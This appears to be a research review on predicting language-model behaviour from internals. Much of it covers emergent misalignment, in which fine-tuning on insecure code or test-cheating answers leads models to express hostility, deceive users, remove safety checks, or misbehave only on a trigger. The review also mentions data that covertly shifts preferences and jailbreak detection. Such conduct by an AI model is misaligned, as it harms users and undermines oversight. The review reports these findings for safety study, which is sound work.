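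A barrier can also appear between models that do exactly the same thing. For example, a network can reproduce its input using two internal units, one that responds to positive inputs and one that responds to negative inputs. If the incoming weights are 1 and −1 and the outgoing weights are also 1 and −1, swapping the units changes both pairs to −1 and 1 but leaves the output unchanged. Averaging the two versions' weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

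This is why Lubana and colleagues specify that the barrier must remain after correcting for such symmetries. Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering that would align their models and found that none was needed, as one would expect for models fine-tuned from the same copy of BERT. The correction matters more for models that started from different random weights. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models, but only after accounting for more kinds of symmetry than earlier methods had.

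For larger models, the results depend on the model family. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that the barrier stays low for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters but is much higher for OLMo-7B. The higher barrier could mean that the OLMo models work differently from each other, or that the alignment missed a symmetry. A forecaster would have to rule out a missed symmetry before treating the high barrier as a sign of different strategies.

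## Can internals forecast the side effects of narrow fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change how it answers unrelated questions. In the best-known example, the task was writing insecure code. A developer would like to know about such side effects before releasing the model, and preferably before training it.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it also wrote that AIs should rule the world and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. The researchers called this **emergent misalignment**, harmful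 behavior that spreads far beyond the task in the fine-tuning data.

The model gave such answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a set of 48, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers picked the eight questions afterward because they drew out interesting behavior. The researchers had fixed the 48 questions in advance, so 5.9% is the fairer estimate.

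The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes several control conditions:

| Fine-tuning data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of insecure code | Often harmful |
| The same requests with secure code | Not harmful |
| The same insecure code, but users ask for it for educational purposes | Not harmful |
| Only 500 different examples of insecure code | Rarely harmful |
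| Insecure code only when the request contains a trigger | Harmful only when the question contains the trigger |

The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with a jailbroken model, which they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often but gave more harmful answers to innocent questions, so its fine-tuning had not simply stopped it from refusing.

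The effect varies a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models with two random seeds each and tested them on 240 new prompts. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned for both seeds after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Training on reckless medical advice, which is closer in content to the test prompts, caused misalignment in all 12.

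### The narrow solution and the general one

Requests for code are in-distribution here, and the unrelated questions are out-of-distribution. Two strategies would produce the code seen in training. The **narrow solution** is to write insecure code when asked for code, and the **general solution** is to act like a harmful character whatever the question. In the control condition where users ask for insecure code for a class, a helpful character would write it too, which may be why that condition prevented the side effects.

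This case is less clear-cut than the parentheses task, where both rules had exact definitions. Nobody can calculate what "a harmful character" would answer, and an affected model only sometimes gives harmful answers.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why training favors the general solution. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the study found that the general solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the training data well with only a small change to the model, and a stable one still fits after small disturbances. If the general solution is better on both counts, that would help explain why ordinary training favors it even though the narrow solution also fits the data.

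Training can find a narrow solution when a penalty discourages changes to the model's other behavior. *Selective Generalization* used the same kind of bad medical advice and added a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on a separate set of alignment examples. This preserved good behavior better than mixing those examples into the training data. Another group independently found that such a penalty works better than mixing for producing models that give bad medical advice but otherwise behave well.

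Zhang and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. They found no schedule that produced a clearly better-behaved model with the same or lower training loss. In most of their other runs, misalignment increased as training loss fell.

The order in which models learn the two behaviors complicates this account. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning on insecure code. By the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so they wrote insecure code before they became broadly hostile. The general solution's advantage may matter mainly late in training, when the model is reducing the last bit of loss, or the first signs of hostility may have been too weak for the test to detect. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, after 38.6% of training progress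 on average.

### A feature that separates affected models

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an internal sign of the general solution. They used a **sparse autoencoder**, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and people can often work out what it represents from the texts that activate it most.

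The search had three steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. Out of 2.1 million features, they kept 1,000 whose average activation had increased the most.
2. They added each feature to the original model's activations to see whether it caused harmful answers, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models to see whether it prevented them.
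3. They examined the ten features with the strongest effects.

The strongest feature is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features respond to sarcasm. Among the models they examined, the increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

That result shows that the feature can detect misalignment, but not that it can forecast it. The researchers measured the feature on the same 44 prompts they used to test for misalignment, so reading the models' answers would have revealed as much. They had also chosen the feature because it was more active in nine of the misaligned models, which makes the perfect separation less surprising.

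A second experiment comes closer to a forecast. The researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment first appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. But the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. A developer who saw this could reasonably expect more incorrect examples to cause misalignment. It's less clear what the feature predicts about the model trained on 5% incorrect data. That model passes the researchers' own test, so a warning about it would be a false alarm unless it misbehaves in some way the 44 prompts don't cover.

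In one example of such hidden misbehavior, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheat, for instance by changing the tests that check the code. The model scored 0% on the main test of misbehavior, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest answers. On other tests, it was also more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks. The feature's higher activity was therefore a sign of behavior that the main test had missed, although a developer who thought to test for deception would have found the problem directly.

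The team acknowledges that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what misbehavior to look for, the fine-tuning was brief, and a model could reliably grade the answers. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but someone would have to recognize it as the one that matters.

### Is the general solution a persona?

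Later work supports the claim that these features affect behavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and suppressing features returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. The web texts most closely associated with the features included recurring stories about villains and domination.

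Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found the relevant directions in the activations of one 14-billion-parameter model before any fine-tuning. The model read the same responses twice, first with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and then with one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations were similar across four unrelated topics. Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions made no difference. Removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which suggests that the task and its side effects relied on the same directions.

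In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. They compared fine-tuned models with models they had only instructed to be evil. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts resembling the training data, whereas the instructed models showed no such consistent pattern. This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't give a model the same character on every prompt, but it doesn't rule out a persona feature that is more active on some prompts than on others.

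They also found that changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example from requests for advice to requests for code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) similarly found that misalignment depends on minor properties of the data. In its experiments, differences in response length explained most of why a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. It reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) is a little more encouraging. Three of the five highest-ranked attention heads were in the same places in every fine-tuned model it examined, though heads in the same place don't necessarily have the same function.

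### Predicting which prompts will go wrong

Li and colleagues also made forecasts before fine-tuning. They ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its activations. Then they ran it on 822 other prompts and measured the distance of each prompt's activations from that average, as 1 minus the cosine similarity. After fine-tuning, another model scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness.

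In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, versus −0.07 for the original models' answers. The models had 14 billion to 32 billion parameters and included recent ones such as Qwen3.5-27B. These results are forecasts in the sense that the distances can be computed without the fine-tuned model.

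The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method predicts a single answer. The researchers grouped prompts by distance, up to 20 at a time, and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also reported the result from the layer that worked best. For the three datasets of bad advice, the closest prompts tended to be more open-ended, and open-ended prompts may simply leave more room for harm. That explanation does not work for insecure code, where the researchers found no strong link between distance and open-endedness.

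More fundamentally, distance predicts where harm will appear, but not whether it will. The secure-code control used the same requests as the insecure-code data, so any distance calculated from the requests alone is the same for both datasets, even though only the insecure code made GPT-4o hostile.

Distance also failed to predict what happened when the researchers reworded a question or added random tokens to the end. A direction they fitted to the fine-tuned model's harmfulness scores did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. But they could fit it only after fine-tuning the model and collecting its answers to hundreds of prompts, so it only forecasts how that model will respond to new wording.

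Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on individual questions before fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on those questions afterward. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation, but the researchers first had to fit their predictor to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions.

### Predicting the effect of a dataset

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) proposed a way to predict changes in a model's character from its training data. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automated procedure starts from a description of a trait, such as "evil", and collects activations from responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The **persona vector** is the average of the first set minus the average of the second. Subtracting it from a model's activations suppresses the trait.

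To make a forecast, the researcher projects the activations for the training data onto this vector, which measures how far they point in its direction. In an invented example with only two activations, the vector is (0.6, 0.8). If one dataset's average activations are (2, 1), the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If a second dataset's average activations are (1, 0.5), the projection is 1, so the first dataset should push the model further toward the trait. This is a real forecast because it requires no training, but it covers only traits that someone has thought to describe.

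Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, instead simulate the effect of training. They average the untrained model's activations *h* over the dataset and add them to its activations *a* on each test question:

*a*_new = *a* + *αh*,

where *α* sets the strength. They then read the answers. One test used harmless-looking data that secretly shifts a model's preferences. These are the shares of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the target:

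| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close, the third is right about the direction of the change but wrong about its size, and the fourth is wrong about the direction. The researchers tried a range of values for *α* and reported the best result. A developer would have to choose *α* without knowing the outcome, so even the close predictions may overstate how accurate the method would be in practice.

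The method predicted almost the same rate of unsafe answers after training on insecure code (44.9%) as on secure code (45.1%). This was roughly right, since the actual rates were 45.4% and 47.9%. But with so little difference between the two, the experiment couldn't test whether the method can predict a contrast.

To forecast side effects before training, Nadaf calculated how the first update would change the weights and how much that change would favor a harmful answer over a harmless one for each group of test questions. These values correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts up to 375 steps later. Most of this correlation, however, arose because some questions were easier to shift than others, whatever the training data. A first step on ordinary chat favored harmful answers slightly more than a first step on insecure code did, so the method can't identify which dataset is dangerous,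 although it can indicate which questions are vulnerable.

A forecast based on the first step of fine-tuning may also miss some dangers. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that fine-tuning can damage safety even if its first step barely moves the model along the directions that safety depends on, because later steps can curve toward them.

These methods have to compete with simply reading the data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset would significantly increase a certain failure, such as flattery or deception. Their forecaster combines four signals:

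- how often that failure appeared in other fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the data pushes toward it, as judged by an AI that reads the data
- the data's strongest push toward any of the failures
- how often the model already chose bad answers before fine-tuning

They fitted the formula on weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets:

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model to be fine-tuned, predicting its own behavior | 0.45 |
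| Leading AI models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.79 |
| The fitted formula | 0.80 |

The formula doesn't use the model's activations. It relies almost entirely on the third signal, which fits the idea that a general solution causes many failures at once. All the datasets had about 1,000 examples, and the outcomes came from multiple-choice questions, which may not match behavior in conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove risky training examples, models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

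Chen and colleagues did not test persona vectors or simulated training on this benchmark. Outside researchers could try both methods on four of the five stronger models, which have open weights, but not on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, because they can't read its activations. Chen and colleagues' forecaster works on all five, and an internal measure would have to beat its AUROC of 0.80 to be worth the extra access.

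## When does a correctly identified strategy give a wrong forecast?

A forecaster can correctly identify the strategy a model uses on familiar data and still be wrong about how it will behave on unfamiliar data. The model may have a second strategy that appears only on unfamiliar inputs, or it may stop using the first one on those inputs. The identification may also be less certain than it looks, because a slightly different set of examples could have led to a different conclusion.

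### A heuristic that familiar data hide

Thirty of the parentheses models that Li and colleagues trained have one layer and were trained without weight decay. They all classify at least 99% of in-distribution strings correctly, and one-layer models never learn nesting, so the obvious forecast is that they count parentheses, which is right for 12 of them. The other 18 call an out-of-distribution string "true" if it starts with an opening parenthesis and "false" if it doesn't.

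These 18 models can't be relying on the first symbol alone on ID data. Every properly nested string starts with an opening parenthesis, but so do about half of the strings with unequal counts, so the heuristic would score only about 75%. On the OOD strings it scores about 55%, because that is the share that start with a closing parenthesis. Someone who saw only this score might take it for guessing or for a half-learned nesting rule. Separating the strings by their first symbol shows what is going on:

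| OOD string | Counting | First symbol | Nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "())(" | True | True | False |
| "))((" | True | False | False |

Li and colleagues suspect a **vestigial circuit**, a mechanism that the model needed early in training but no longer needs. On this view, the models first classified strings by their first symbol, then learned a better method and suppressed the first-symbol heuristic on ID strings but not on OOD ones. Many one-layer models that ended up counting went through a stage with about 55% OOD accuracy, and checkpoints saved during that stage almost always classified strings by their first symbol.

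This would explain why the heuristic survived only in models trained without weight decay. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every step, and training restores only those that still reduce the error, so a circuit that no longer helps on the training data fades away.

The models may not have had to suppress anything. Suppose a model answers "true" only if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening parenthesis. This rule classifies every ID string correctly. On the OOD strings, where the counts are always equal, it gives the same answers as the first-symbol heuristic. The check on the first symbol could be left over from early training and make no difference until the data change. Weight decay would remove it for the same reason as before.

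Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention another leftover, neurons that respond to only one output class. These neurons looked like a promising way to understand a network, but later research found that they harm performance and are remnants of early training. A developer with saved checkpoints can look for heuristics the model used earlier and test whether any survive. Training with weight decay may also help, but it affects which rule a model learns.

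### A head that changes its role

The attention heads that predict nesting can also behave differently on new data. Sign-matching heads should favor positions without violations on out-of-distribution strings, because none of those strings end in a violation. But a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on in-distribution strings favored positions with violations instead. No violation-detecting head made the opposite switch.

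Calling this a change of role may be misleading. The ID strings used to classify the heads all have unequal counts, so they end above or below depth zero, whereas every OOD string ends at exactly zero. Two heads that differ only in whether they treat a final depth of zero like a positive or a negative depth would therefore look the same on ID data.

The switch matters less for forecasting the model's rule than for predicting what will happen if someone removes a head.

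### A good strategy that the model abandons

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, studied a language model that writes out its reasoning, which makes its strategy easier to see. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended mostly on correct answers. Each problem gives the model an output and the code for a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model has to find several inputs that produce that output.

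Suppose each output digit is the difference between two neighboring input digits, with the last digit compared to the first. If the output is 22, the model can **derive** that the two input digits must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 all work. Or it can **enumerate**, guessing whole strings and checking each one. Pang and Wang had another language model classify the written reasoning as deriving or enumerating, and its labels matched theirs on 96 of 100 samples.

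On familiar problems, which had outputs of four to six digits and asked for two answers, the trained model used derivation 85% of the time and scored about 91%. The researchers then made the problems harder in four ways. When the only change was asking for more answers, accuracy stayed above 80%. On the other three shifts, the model used derivation less than half the time. On the largest shift, which involved functions whose output is longer or shorter than the input, the model averaged 48% derivation and 5% accuracy over three training runs. In most of its failures, it kept guessing in a loop until it reached the length limit.

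A forecaster who had seen only the model's main strategy, derivation, would have expected the model to keep using it. But the model already used enumeration on 15% of the familiar problems, which was a warning that this forecast could be wrong.

The remedy was to give half of the training problems exactly one correct input. Guessing rarely works on these, because there are 100,000 possible five-digit strings, so derivation has a clearer advantage in earning reward. Accuracy on familiar problems hardly changed. On the largest shift, the rate of derivation rose to 93% and accuracy to 22%.

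So even a correct forecast that the model will use derivation is little help in predicting how many answers will be right. When three quarters of the training problems had a single solution, the model used derivation even more but was less accurate than with an even mix. It made more mistakes in carrying out the steps and sometimes gave fewer answers than the problem required.

It is unclear how common this kind of collapse is. Pang and Wang chose their model because a weaker one never learned the task well and a stronger one mastered it almost immediately. They did find the same pattern with a second set of functions. They also found that a probe could partly predict the model's strategy on shifted problems before the model wrote any reasoning. But they trained the probe on labeled examples from those same shifts, so a developer who had only familiar data could not have used this method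 to predict the collapse.

### A circuit that works for only some new facts

A model can also keep using a sound procedure that doesn't extend to everything it learns later. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combine two of them. To take an everyday example, a model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to answer when Barack's wife was born. The circuit that does this retrieves "Michelle" in the middle layers and then looks up her birth year.

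During training, 5% of the facts appeared only individually. One model learned to combine these too, but only long after it had mastered the training questions, an example of grokking. The researchers could read the linking entity, the equivalent of "Michelle", from the model's middle layers.

They then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 new facts. When a question needed a new fact in the first step, the model could often find the linking entity and complete the second step right away. When the new fact was needed in the second step, the model found the linking entity but not the answer. Someone who had identified the circuit and concluded that the model could combine any two facts it knew would have been wrong about these questions.

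Examining the circuit was still more informative than measuring accuracy alone. A model trained on a different mix of questions did about as well on the original test, but its middle layers did not contain the linking entity. It memorized the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones in either order. The experiments used only Transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer, because standard ones do poorly on this task even after long training.

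### Circuits and features that depend on the data

The descriptions so far were accurate for the data they were based on. With circuits, even that is in doubt, because a search can return different circuits for the same model and task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) redrew a task's examples 100 times with replacement, so that each new dataset repeated some examples and left out others. They searched for the circuit each time. The Jaccard overlap between two of these circuits averaged only 0.56 across three language models and three tasks.

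The overlap was higher for newly generated prompts (0.79) and reworded ones (0.80). Redrawing with replacement leaves out about 37% of the original examples on average, so the lower figure may partly reflect less varied data. But there is also real variation between inputs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its average effect, even when the researchers measured the effect exactly. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

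Changing the search settings could make a bigger difference. In one Llama model, two circuits for the same task had nine and six connections but shared only one, an overlap of 0.07. Each circuit by itself disagreed with the full model on 69% of the prompts, so neither would have been a good basis for a forecast.

This variation matters for any forecast that compares circuits between domains. If circuits from two samples of photos overlap by 0.56, the same overlap between a circuit from photos and one from paintings is not evidence of a shift. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn datasets. They acknowledge that a stable core might exist even when the less important connections keep changing.

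The features that sparse autoencoders find can also vary, depending on the starting weights and the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting weights learn different features, although each set as a whole covers a similar subspace. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers found using chat-formatted text and that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

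### Certified circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy for unstable circuits. They run an existing search method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and count how often it selects each component. They include a component if the search selects it in clearly more than a share *τ* of the subsets, and exclude it if the search leaves it out that often. Otherwise they make no decision about the component and omit it from the final circuit.

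With 99.9% confidence, the decisions it does make would stay the same after any *r* additions, removals or replacements in the dataset, where

*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*⌋

and *p* is the probability of leaving each example out of a subset. The researchers' usual settings for images, *τ* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, give log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the guarantee covers just one change. Raising *p* to 0.99 would extend it to 59 changes, but each search would then have only about 1% of the examples to work with.

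The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and often more accurate. The researchers tested a circuit for one class of images by switching off the rest of the network and measuring accuracy on images of that class. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photos, certified circuits averaged 94% and ordinary circuits 60%. The full network scored 7%.

The gap between 94% and 7% should make forecasters cautious. The test for each circuit contained only images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get 100% on crocodiles. The full network also still has the components that the circuit leaves out. The certified circuit for digital watches kept neurons that respond to watch faces and dropped others that respond to hands and wrists. If the full network relies on wrists, a forecast based on the circuit will miss the resulting mistakes. Certification makes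 a circuit more reproducible, but researchers still have to check that the circuit predicts what the full network does.

### Extra active features as a sign of shift

A forecaster might also want to know when a new input is too unfamiliar for the forecast to apply. Suresh and colleagues try to detect such inputs by counting how many sparse-autoencoder features each one activates. This method doesn't require any particular feature to be stable or understandable.

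Researchers trained a small language model on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then introduced typos. The number of active features rose almost steadily with the share of misspelled words. With a typo in every word, it was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

Their **energy score** combines unusual features with the autoencoder's reconstruction error:

*F*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / *s* + Σ *z*ᵢ log((1 − *p*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ).

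Here *x* is the model's activations, *x̂* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and *s* is the median error on the autoencoder's training data. Feature *i* has strength *z*ᵢ and was active on a share *p*ᵢ of the training examples. A feature active on 1% of them adds 4.6 per unit of strength, while one active on half adds nothing.

Typos also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. With typos in 5% of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. In Llama, the number of active features rose as accuracy fell, but the typos could have caused both changes, so this doesn't show that the count can identify which answers will be wrong. A spell-checker can also detect typos, so the score is more useful for shifts that are harder to see. The researchers report that it flags successful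 jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

### Tests a forecast should pass

An untrained network is a control that is easy to run. It has not learned a strategy, so if a method finds equally convincing structure in it, that structure must come from the inputs, the architecture or the method. Biderman and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that affect the output most, give plausible results on untrained networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the same problem for automated measures of how interpretable a network is. A pattern in an untrained network might still help with forecasting, since the initial weights influence which rule a parentheses model learns, but it would not be evidence that the model already has a strategy.

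The test data should include inputs for which rival explanations predict different outputs. Biderman and colleagues recommend shifts that preserve the proposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model write the masculine "el" could represent either "doctor" or "male". Both readings fit the training data perfectly, and only new sentences, such as one about a female doctor, can distinguish them. Similarly, out-of-distribution strings that start with an opening parenthesis can't distinguish counting from the first-symbol heuristic, and strings that start with a closing parenthesis can't distinguish the heuristic from nesting.

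Forecasters should also test their method on models trained with settings that were not used to develop it. In the parentheses study, hyperparameters were the best predictor, but they became nearly useless when the researchers held out whole settings. Biderman and colleagues cite a study that tracked circuits across model sizes and stages of training and found that the general mechanism stayed much the same while the neurons involved kept changing. A forecast based on the mechanism is therefore more likely to hold for another model than one based on particular neurons.

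Forecasters should fix their predictions before they see the results. Otherwise, they can keep adjusting a cutoff or a circuit size until the forecast fits, as Banerjee and colleagues did when they chose the circuit sizes that correlated best with OOD accuracy. Biderman and colleagues describe a case in which the developers of the Pythia language models predicted, before running their experiments, that models would be more likely to memorize text they saw later in training. The first experiments found no such effect, but later studies with better methods did.
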